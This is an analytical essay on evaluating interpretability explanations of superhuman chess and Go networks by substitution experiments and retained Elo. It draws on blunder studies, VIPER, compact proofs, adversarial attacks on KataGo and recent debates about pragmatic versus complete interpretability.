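Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero had learned and people had not. They took two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo apart and kept only the positions where the two policies' top moves differed. By the Elo formula, the stronger version should score about 0.61 against the weaker, though a footnote in the paper gives 0.68.

In these positions they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that distinguished them. They excluded pairs of lines with nearly equal values, where the preference might be arbitrary. They then discarded 97.6% of the candidate concepts because an earlier version of AlphaZero couldn't learn them from examples or had already learned too much about them. Of the rest, they removed the 27.1% that didn't fit AlphaZero's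 games better than human games. Four top grandmasters studied examples of the surviving concepts and afterwards found AlphaZero's moves more often than before.

It was sensible to look at the positions where the two players disagree, but this can't show that the 75 points came from a few positions. Neither player gains on the other when they choose the same move, so all of the difference between them comes from their disagreements, whether the advantage is concentrated in a few positions or spread across many. Telling these apart requires knowing how much of the total comes from the disagreements with the highest stakes.

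*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* selects even more strictly. The study started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move. It removed those that a smaller Leela network could solve and then those that the main network could not, leaving 22,500 (2.5%). In these positions, the main network represents future moves clearly enough that a simple probe could read off the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

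The selection also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% in the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The evidence of look-ahead was weaker in the puzzles without this pattern, and the study does not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Because the researchers kept only puzzles that the stronger network solves and the weaker one fails, the sample shows how Leela might gain a large advantage in a critical position, but not how often it gets the chance in a game.

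Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) made a similar selection with a single network in *Playing Dumb*. They used Maia-2, which predicts human players' moves and takes their rating as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which the network blunders when given a low rating and finds the best move when given a high one. They counted a move as a blunder only if it lowered the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, so the sample could not show an advantage that comes from avoiding many smaller losses.

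Jiao and colleagues found that probes for 172 chess concepts in Maia-2 were about 96% accurate on average, and that accuracy hardly changed with the rating given to the network. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. So Maia-2 mostly had the information it needed even when it blundered, and the low rating changed how it used that information. A substitute could likewise represent every relevant concept in a critical position and still play the losing move.

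### Human errors in solved endgames

Anderson and colleagues selected positions by piece count rather than by disagreement. They used endgames with at most six pieces, for which *tablebases* list the result of perfect play after every legal move. Their data included 24.6 million such positions from amateur games on an internet chess server and 880,000 from international tournaments. They defined a blunder as any move that worsens the theoretical result, and a position's *blunder potential* β as the share of its legal moves that are blunders.

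A simple model fitted the data quite well. It treats a player as c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, so that

blunder rate = β/(c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was c = 15 for the amateurs and c = 100 for the tournament players. These rates follow from the formula.

| Legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs blunder | Tournament players blunder | Difference in percentage points |
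|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% | 5.3 |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% | 29.2 |

The gap between the groups is almost 50 times as wide in the most dangerous of these positions as in the safest. The amateurs had only three minutes for the whole game, so the gap reflects time pressure as well as skill. But the same pattern held within each group. A higher rating reduced blunders by about the same proportion at every level of danger, so the absolute reduction was larger in more dangerous positions, where blunders were more common.

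This is good evidence that skill matters most in the most dangerous positions, but it has two limits. First, how much positions at each level of danger contribute to the total advantage also depends on how often they occur. Second, a move in these endgames either changes the theoretical result or counts as harmless, so the data could not have shown an advantage made up of many small improvements.

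One result gives the diffuse account some support. Raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the error rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. A player who can steer the opponent into dangerous positions therefore gains a lot, and may do so through a series of moves, none of which would stand out in a tablebase.

Anderson and colleagues also found that the blunder rate generally kept rising with the number of losing moves. They had suggested that people might blunder less when only one move is sound, because that move is often obvious, as in a forced recapture, but such cases didn't dominate the data. In some common positions, strong players blundered as often as weak ones, and in a few they blundered more, so greater strength was no advantage there, however high the stakes.

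### How often the stronger player's moves are needed

Searching longer makes a Go program much stronger, but in most positions it doesn't improve the move. In *Learning to Stop*, Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020) ran searches of 6,400 simulations on full-sized Go boards. In more than 62% of positions, one simulation was enough, because the program's first choice was already about as good as its final one and it never switched to a clearly worse move along the way. On average, it needed 692 simulations to settle. Yet AlphaGo Zero with search wins more than 99% of its games against its own network without search. If AlphaGo Zero behaves like the program in *Learning to Stop*, nearly all of that advantage comes from fewer than 38% of the positions, which is a minority but still a large part of the game.

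Lan and colleagues then trained a network to predict whether further search could matter, and stopped the search when the network predicted it could not. They tested this in NoGo, a variant of Go in which captures are illegal. The program played about 2.5 times as fast with a similar win rate. When it used the saved time to search harder positions longer, so that both versions averaged the same number of simulations, it won 61% of its games against the original. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 78 points from reallocating search alone.

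In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) asked how much a cheater gains from occasional help. Two copies of Stockfish set to a rating of 1500 played each other, and White could get a limited number of moves from a copy set to 3190. Each score below is an average over a million games.

| Help for White | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move, chosen at random | 0.512 |
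| Five moves, chosen at random | 0.585 |
| One well-timed move | 0.705 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 |
| Four well-timed moves | 0.907 |

One well-timed move added 0.19, almost three times as much as five random ones. For one or two moves, Keren's program helped only when the expected gain was at least as large as the gain from waiting for a better moment. For four moves, it used a simpler rule. It simulated several moves by the weak player, compared their average value with that of the strong player's moves, and stepped in if the gap was wide enough. The gap reflects both the stakes and the likelihood of error, so the rule ignores forced recaptures, which the weak player finds too.

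Much of the advantage between these two players is clearly concentrated in a few positions, but this may not be true of two superhuman networks. Stockfish's lower settings weaken it partly by making it choose inferior moves at random, so its mistakes may be larger and more isolated than a trained network's.

The opponent was also weak. Four good moves closed about 81% of the gap between White's normal score and a perfect one, but they were worth about 385 Elo, while the two settings are nominally 1,690 Elo apart. A few strong moves are enough to beat a player rated 1500, but White would need to play well for the whole game to hold its own against one rated 3190.

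### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

If a strong player's advantage lay mostly in tactical positions, training a network on tactical puzzles should make it stronger. Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4, the Leela network that Lin and colleagues studied, on puzzle solutions for 2,000 steps and tested it on 100,000 other puzzles.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All puzzles solved | 93.9% | 96.8% |
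| Puzzles rated 2400 or higher solved | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| Searchless Elo | 2374 | 2116 |

The network solved about half of the puzzles it used to fail, but lost 258 Elo. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

Miłosz and colleagues blame the mismatch between the training positions, which came from a puzzle collection, and the positions in the network's own games. The network chose better moves on the puzzles but played worse over whole games. The puzzles may also have hurt its play because each one has a winning move. A network trained only on puzzles could learn to play as if every position had one, and give up material for attacks that don't work.

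The result rules out the simplest tactical account, in which a better puzzle solver is a better player. It doesn't rule out an advantage concentrated in a few critical positions, because those positions may differ between real games and puzzles. In real games, many of them require a player to stop a threat or avoid a tempting mistake. But the loss could just as well be spread over many moves. Against an equal opponent, losing about 0.008 of expected score per move over 40 moves would produce a 258 Elo drop.

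Miłosz and colleagues trained eight other versions by self-play, and these showed little connection between puzzle-solving and strength. All eight gained between 0.15 and 1.05 percentage points on the puzzles, while their ratings ranged from 6 below the original's to 17 above it. The version that solved the most puzzles had the lowest rating of the eight, though the rating was not statistically different from the original's. The forgotten puzzles also suggest a weak connection, since removing Leela's last layer restored many of their solutions but made the network far weaker.

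More direct evidence for a diffuse advantage comes from CartPole, a much simpler task in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, ranked situations by how much the choice of action matters, then compared a good program with a poor one. The two programs chose the same action 80% of the time in the most important 10% of situations, and differed mostly in the less important ones. Pouget and colleagues suggest that programs learn to handle the most important situations first. If chess networks develop in the same way, a merely strong network may already handle most critical positions, and a superhuman one may be ahead mainly in the rest. Balancing a pole is very different from chess, though, so this result is only a reason to test the idea.

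### Weighting positions by stakes

A substitute trained to agree with a network as often as possible treats a choice worth 0.001 and a choice worth 0.5 as equally important. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, correct this with a method called VIPER, which turns a trained network's behaviour into a decision tree. Like DAgger, it trains on situations from the imitator's own play, but it draws each training situation s with a probability proportional to

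w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the value if the network keeps control, and the minimum is over all available actions. The weight is therefore the value lost by taking the worst action.

Bastani and colleagues use a constructed task to show why measuring an imitator by its agreement with the expert can mislead. One imitator departs from the expert at a single step and earns nothing, while another departs at almost every step and earns nearly the full reward. Counting disagreements therefore ranks the useless imitator first, and counting lost value ranks them correctly.

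They also compared VIPER with unweighted DAgger on the video game Pong, where the best possible result is a 21-point lead. The table gives the number of *nodes* (questions and end points) in the smallest tree that reached each result.

| Points ahead | VIPER | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

Bastani and colleagues think the likely reason VIPER's trees are smaller is that it prioritizes accuracy in critical situations. Smaller trees are also easier to read, so the weighting improves the explanation as well as the score. However, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to tasks with several players.

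A program that scores perfectly in trials can still fail in rare cases. In a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in trials. Bastani and colleagues then used a program that checks logical formulas to search for a starting position from which the tree could lose. They found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball, and fixed this by adding one rule at the top of the tree. No one can check a whole chess program this way, so researchers have to look for such failures by playing many games.

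VIPER's weight would need changing for chess, because there the worst legal move is terrible in nearly every undecided position. The gap to the second-best move would distinguish positions better, but it would spend training effort on recaptures that the substitute already finds. A more direct approach is to train the substitute to minimise the value it loses:

expected loss = Σ p(a) × (Q₁ − Q(a))

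where p(a) is the probability that the altered network plays move a. A recapture then stops counting once the network finds it reliably, and two equally good moves no longer cause trouble. The cost is that someone has to evaluate every legal move in every training position. Those positions should also come from the altered network's own games, as they do in VIPER. Otherwise the training could repeat the puzzle experiment and improve the substitute on critical positions that it seldom reaches.

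### A player that switches between network and substitute

A more decisive test would use a mixed player that relies on the intact network in the most critical x% of positions and the substitute everywhere else. Pouget and colleagues did something similar in simple video games. They kept a trained program's choices in the situations they ranked as most important and had it repeat its previous action in all others. The table shows how much of the trained program they had to keep to recover 90% of its performance.

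| Task | Share of situations | Share of steps in play |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 22% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 93% |

The two shares can differ greatly because some situations come up far more often than others. In Space Invaders, the original program was still making almost every decision. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) explains that the opposite can also happen. A ranking may favour important but rare situations, so the program keeps many of its original choices but seldom uses them. In a chess test, x should therefore be the share of moves that the intact network makes in the mixed player's games.

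The test could run as follows:

1. Let the substitute-based network play, and have a strong engine with a deep search evaluate every legal move in the positions it reaches.
2. Estimate how much the substitute's choice would lose in each position.
3. Set a threshold so that the intact network takes over in x% of positions, and adjust it until x is right in the mixed player's own games.
4. Play matches for several values of x, with the same openings and search settings each time.
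5. Repeat the matches with the intact network taking over at random moments, and plot Elo against x for both.

If the program uses search, whichever network is in charge of a move should run the whole search for it.

Suppose the intact network is rated 3600 and the substitute version 3100, and that losses are additive. The table compares an advantage spread evenly over all moves with one in which 5% of the moves account for 80% of the loss and 20% account for 95%.

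| Moves made by the intact network | Evenly spread | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3100 | 3100 |
| 5% | 3165 | 3537 |
| 20% | 3288 | 3584 |
| 100% | 3600 | 3600 |

At 5% the two accounts differ by more than 370 points, so matches of 1,000 games would easily tell them apart.

A second set of matches should use positions ranked by the gap between the best and second-best moves, ignoring the substitute's errors. If Elo rises quickly with x under the first ranking but slowly under this one, a few mistakes cause most of the Elo loss, but they don't occur mainly in the positions where that gap is largest.

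Testing with the mixed player could underestimate the value of a critical move. If the intact network sacrifices a rook and the substitute then takes over, the substitute may fail to continue the attack. Keren's results show how much the follow-up matters. From positions worth 0.75 at move 30, the engine set to 1500 scored 0.81 on average, while people with a similar rating on Lichess scored 0.64. A researcher could therefore also let the intact network keep control for the next few moves and see whether the curve rises much faster.

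As a further check, the roles can be reversed so that the substitute plays the most critical x% of moves and the intact network plays the rest. If the network's advantage lies in a few positions, the rating should fall steeply even when x is small, whereas if it is spread across many, most of the rating should remain until x is large.

No one appears to have published such curves for a superhuman chess network. The early-stopping program of Lan and colleagues uses the closest method, because it chooses a move quickly in some positions and runs a full search in others. But both choices come from the same network, so the experiment shows where search is needed but not where an explanation would fall short.

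## Does retained strength show that the network is understood?

Suppose someone replaces every layer of a chess network with substitutes built from an explanation, and the altered network plays within 50 Elo of the original. The natural argument from this result runs as follows:

1. The substitutes do only what the explanation says.
2. With the substitutes in place, the network plays nearly as well as before.
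3. So the explanation captures what makes the network strong.

A researcher can check the first premise before the match, and the match tests the second. But the conclusion also requires two assumptions, either of which can be false: that a person can understand the explanation, and that the substitutes get their strength in the same way as the original parts.

### Copying the network

Retained strength alone doesn't show that the network is understood. A program built from a list of the network's weights would retain all of its Elo, because the list describes the network exactly, but it would explain nothing. The earlier rule that a person must be able to write the explanation down and dispute it piece by piece is meant to exclude this case. But the rule doesn't limit the number of pieces, so a list of 191 million weights could still pass if each weight counts as a statement.

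Daniel Filan's *Challenge* (2021) asks readers to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. Someone who succeeded could say how the program would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent who mimics its moves, without playing it out. They could also write a new program that plays the same way without copying the original's numbers. A commenter asked whether this just means being able to play the program on even terms. Filan replied that full knowledge would probably allow even play, apart from the program's advantage in computation. But he didn't consider even play sufficient, because a person could plausibly manage it without knowing everything the program knows.

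Another commenter, Richard Ngo, objected to the word "know". He would say that a sorting algorithm sorts lists, but not that it knows how to, and he asked Filan to restate the challenge without the word. One way to do so is in terms of retained Elo, which measures only how well a program plays. The commenters' other examples show what this measure leaves out.

One suggestion is that much of a Go program's knowledge could be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board. The weights would be whatever numbers best predict the winner, with no simpler reason behind them for a person to learn. To test how much the exact weights matter, a researcher could sort the features into 50 groups, give every feature in a group the same weight, and measure the program's Elo in matches. If it loses 30 Elo, the exact weights hardly matter. If it loses 500, much of its strength probably depends on differences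 between weights within a group, and a short account based on those groups will miss it.

The same commenter brought up endgame tablebases. Each entry is clear, for example that a certain position is a win for White, and a program that looks up its moves in the table never makes a mistake in those endgames. But nobody can keep the whole table in mind, and the entries don't explain why White wins. A person with the table can answer any single question about these endgames without having an overview of them, and a match can't distinguish this kind of understanding from an overview.

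### Charging for length

The usual reply is that a long explanation should count for less. In a comment on Bushnaq's *Shortform*, Leo Gao proposed treating explainability as a second axis alongside the performance a substitute preserves. Progress then means improving one without reducing the other. For a game-playing network, researchers could plot retained Elo against the size of the explanation.

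Nisan, another of Filan's commenters, suggested measuring size by whether the program's knowledge would fit into a one-year training programme for professionals. At one statement a minute, a working year of 2,000 hours has room for 120,000 statements. The ratings below are invented, but the last two sizes are real. Lin and colleagues' 15 transcoders for Leela have 245,760 features in total, and Monroe and colleagues' large network has 191 million weights.

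| Explanation | Statements | Reading time | Retained Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | 200 | 3 hours | 2700 |
| Rules for each layer | 5,000 | 2 weeks | 3100 |
| Every transcoder feature | 245,760 | 2 years | 3450 |
| The weights themselves | 191 million | 1,600 years | 3600 |

On a plot of retained Elo against length, a copy of the weights has the highest rating but is far too long to read. The third explanation retains 350 points more than the second but takes about 50 times as long to read. A new explanation is an improvement if it retains more Elo at the same length or the same Elo at a shorter one.

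Counting the statements in an explanation misses how much computation they do. A few thousand lines of code could contain the rules of chess, the training algorithm and the random seed, and retrain the network before the first move. One commenter imagined a Go program that trains for a million years and then plays. Another, Donald Hobson, noted that brute-force search is easy to write, but its author still doesn't know which moves it will choose. The measure of an explanation's size therefore has to include its computation as well as its text.

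### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy, and counts the arithmetic the proof requires, where less is better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

The networks in the experiment were tiny, with one attention layer and no MLPs. Each read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The explanation is that the attention module gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies the numbers it gives weight to. The 151 networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

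Without any explanation, a proof requires running the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Using more of the explanation shortens the proof but weakens the guarantee.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the network as three separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The guarantee falls because a proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*, which means setting the unexplained parts to the values that would harm performance most. A vague explanation therefore gets a poor guarantee even if the network works well in practice. The evidence also suggests that more accurate explanations get better guarantees. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that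 fitted the explanation more closely.

A low guarantee doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation is bad, because the result also depends on how skilfully the prover uses it. For example, one algebraic trick relies on some quantities in the network barely varying. Without this trick, the guarantee in the last row drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

The method is far from working on a chess network. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors would combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. This happened within a single layer, and a Leela network has 15. A match avoids the problem because it measures the errors as they actually combine, but it lacks the proof's main advantage, a guarantee that covers every possible input, however rare.

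### The same strength by different means

A substitute can be short, readable and strong for reasons unrelated to the original network. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation would be an example if someone presented it as an explanation of the network that replaced it.

One check is how often the altered and intact networks choose the same move, but requiring perfect agreement would be too strict. Hobson pointed out that a second team could train a Go program with a different random seed and slightly different settings, and it would play about as well but choose different moves in many positions. Only an exact copy, including the seed, would reproduce every move, and nobody can explain a seed that was chosen arbitrarily.

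A better comparison is with a separately trained network of the same strength. Suppose that network picks the same move as the intact network in 70% of positions. If the altered network matches the intact one in 72% of positions, the explanation may describe little more than good chess in general. If it matches in 90%, the explanation captures something particular to the intact network.

Agreement on mistakes is stronger evidence than agreement on good moves, since good players often choose the same move because it is best. A researcher could collect positions where the intact network makes an error and count how often the altered network makes the same one, which an unrelated player would rarely do.

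Researchers can also change a position and check whether both networks' outputs change in similar ways. In the earlier example with a checkmate on h7, removing an irrelevant White pawn made Leela far more likely to play the mating move. A faithful substitute should show a similar increase in that move's probability.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) systematically tests how Leela Zero, an open-source Go network with 47 million parameters, handles *ladders*. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and a single stone in the path can let the group escape. In 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether such a stone was present, the network gave the chasing move an average probability of about 39.7% without the stone and 3.4% with it, a change of 2.45 on Du's logarithmic scale.

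The same positions could test a substitute. If the altered network's probability fell only from 39.7% to 20%, the change would be 0.68, or 28% of the original effect. The altered network would lack most of the original's response to ladders, even if its Elo had hardly changed. But this tests only one pattern, and a broad explanation would need many such sets of positions.

The most demanding version of the test intervenes inside both the original network and the substitute. If, according to the explanation, a feature carries information about the pawn, then removing that feature from the original should have the same effect as removing the matching part from the substitute. A substitute that only plays good chess usually has no part that matches the feature.

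An explanation can identify a real mechanism and still predict the wrong move. In the forgotten puzzles, where Leela's last layers drop a solution that earlier layers had found, Sandmann and colleagues could often read the player's next move in the solution from the network's activations. In 97.0% of these puzzles, Leela's value head also rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move Leela played. Someone who had explained only the look-ahead would have expected Leela to play the correct move.

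### Scores above 100%

A substitute based on the look-ahead alone might solve those puzzles and play better than the original. When Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela away from caution, it solved about a third of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved. If a less cautious substitute raised the network's rating without search from 2268 to 2300, its retained share would be 102%, counting the network with no working layers as 0%.

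This substitute misdescribes the network, because the original makes mistakes that the substitute doesn't. Those mistakes may be the most important thing to reproduce if the aim is to find where a network fails. The extra 2% should therefore count as an error, just as a loss of 2% would.

The improvement could still be evidence of understanding if the researcher predicted it. Otherwise, it shows only that the substitute plays differently from the network. A researcher who claims that excessive caution costs the network strength could build two substitutes, one with the caution and one without, and list beforehand the positions in which their moves should differ. The cautious version should make the network's mistakes and score close to 100%. The other should be stronger, mainly because it plays better moves in the listed positions.

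A substitute's improvements on the network can also hide its errors. Suppose a substitute loses 0.10 of expected score per game through its own errors and gains 0.10 by correcting the network's. Its Elo equals the network's, so the retained share is 100% even though the substitute plays differently in positions that matter. A deep search can estimate what each changed move gains or loses, and a report should give the total gains and total losses separately.

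### Positions that ordinary games never reach

Elo is an average over games, so play in rare positions barely affects it. Weighting positions by their stakes doesn't help if the games never reach them. The best-documented case is KataGo, the Go program whose ratings at different search budgets appeared earlier.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The best of them won more than 97% of its games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. By the Elo formula, a score of 97% implies a lead of about 600 points, yet this program loses to human amateurs. It wins by leading KataGo into serious blunders that ordinary opponents almost never provoke.

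The same experiments show that an ordinary match can reveal little about such a weakness. An earlier adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to make one particular blunder. The researchers added a hand-written rule that makes this blunder impossible. With neither version using search, the protected one won 456 of 1,000 games against the unprotected one. That match alone would put the protected version about 31 Elo behind, even though it can no longer make the blunder.

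A substitute could remove or introduce a flaw like this with almost no effect on its rating. Suppose the critical positions arise in one ordinary game in 1,000, and that the altered network loses all those games while the original wins half. The difference is 0.0005 points per game, or about 0.35 Elo. Measuring the rating that precisely would take nearly four million games of Go.

The flaw has been hard to fix, even for people who knew about it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences, none of which worked: training KataGo on examples of the attack, training it in repeated rounds against new attackers, and replacing its convolutional network with a transformer. After the first defence, KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but it lost to a slightly modified one that was trained further using 8% of the computation spent on the defence. After the second, a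 new variant of the adversary won 90% of its games.

KataGo's developers began some of its training games from positions that contain the weakness. This made the attack harder, but *Beyond the Board* reports that a newly trained adversary still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits per move, and 27% at 65,536 visits. The paper also identifies a different kind of weakness.

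Researchers running a substitution experiment should play the known adversaries against both networks. If an adversary beats the original 97% of the time and the altered network only 20%, the explanation leaves out whatever causes the blunders, even if the substitute looks like an improvement. Researchers should also train a new adversary against the altered network, because the substitutes may introduce new weaknesses.

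Unusual starting positions can reveal problems without an adversary. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes training KataGo on a single Go problem that people had already tried to solve many times. The problem combined large fights and unusual shapes, which it names as weaknesses of modern programs. The training games started from positions throughout the known solution attempts, with each move number about equally likely, because drawing evenly from all the positions would mostly have selected endings with almost nothing left to play. Matches between an intact and an altered network could start from positions chosen this way.

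### Complete accounts and useful tools

All these checks assume that a nearly complete account of a network is worth having. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to aim for one.

Filan set his challenge because he thought it was important to understand the computation inside the most advanced networks before people build much more capable ones. He expected success to take at least ten person-years. He called this a massive, heroic effort, and said such efforts sometimes work. Ngo doubted that the goal was realistic. He compared it to turning an athlete's instincts into a list of propositions, and worried that AI safety plans had come to depend on very optimistic expectations of interpretability.

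Two leading teams have since moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by results. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends working on tasks that use current models and have testable outcomes.

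Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break networks into readable components and describe how they work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is the need to find out why models have misbehaved in specific incidents. The team can work on both problems without explaining everything a model does.

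Others think complete accounts have become more realistic. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in an essay that most neurons have one main function and that poor tools made them look more confusing than they are. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now puts the figure at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500. For the larger model Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is about 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately.

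Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that these percentages aren't directly comparable. The standard for "one main job" is also disputed. Nanda considers it too loose, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron with a clear main job may do something else in combination with others.

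A substitution experiment on a chess network could test part of this disagreement. A researcher would describe each neuron's main role in a sentence, turn the sentences into code, and run the network with that code in place of the neurons. If 90% of the neurons had clear descriptions but the network fell to a beginner's level, most of its skill would depend on the other neurons, on secondary roles, or on exact activation values that the sentences leave out. If the network kept most of its strength, the case for complete accounts would be much stronger. The OthelloGPT experiment didn't settle this, because its trees replaced only the neurons they already described well.

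Retained Elo matters less to researchers who judge tools by their practical use, because nobody needs a readable network to play chess. For them, a better test would be to find a weakness like KataGo's by studying the network, before any adversary has exploited it. Researchers discovered that weakness by training an opponent with up to 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and other methods could try to use less. A good explanation of a single misjudgement might pass this test even if substitutes built from it retained almost no Elo. To check such an explanation, a researcher would use it to predict which positions KataGo misjudges, then have KataGo play from those positions and from similar ones it is expected to judge correctly.
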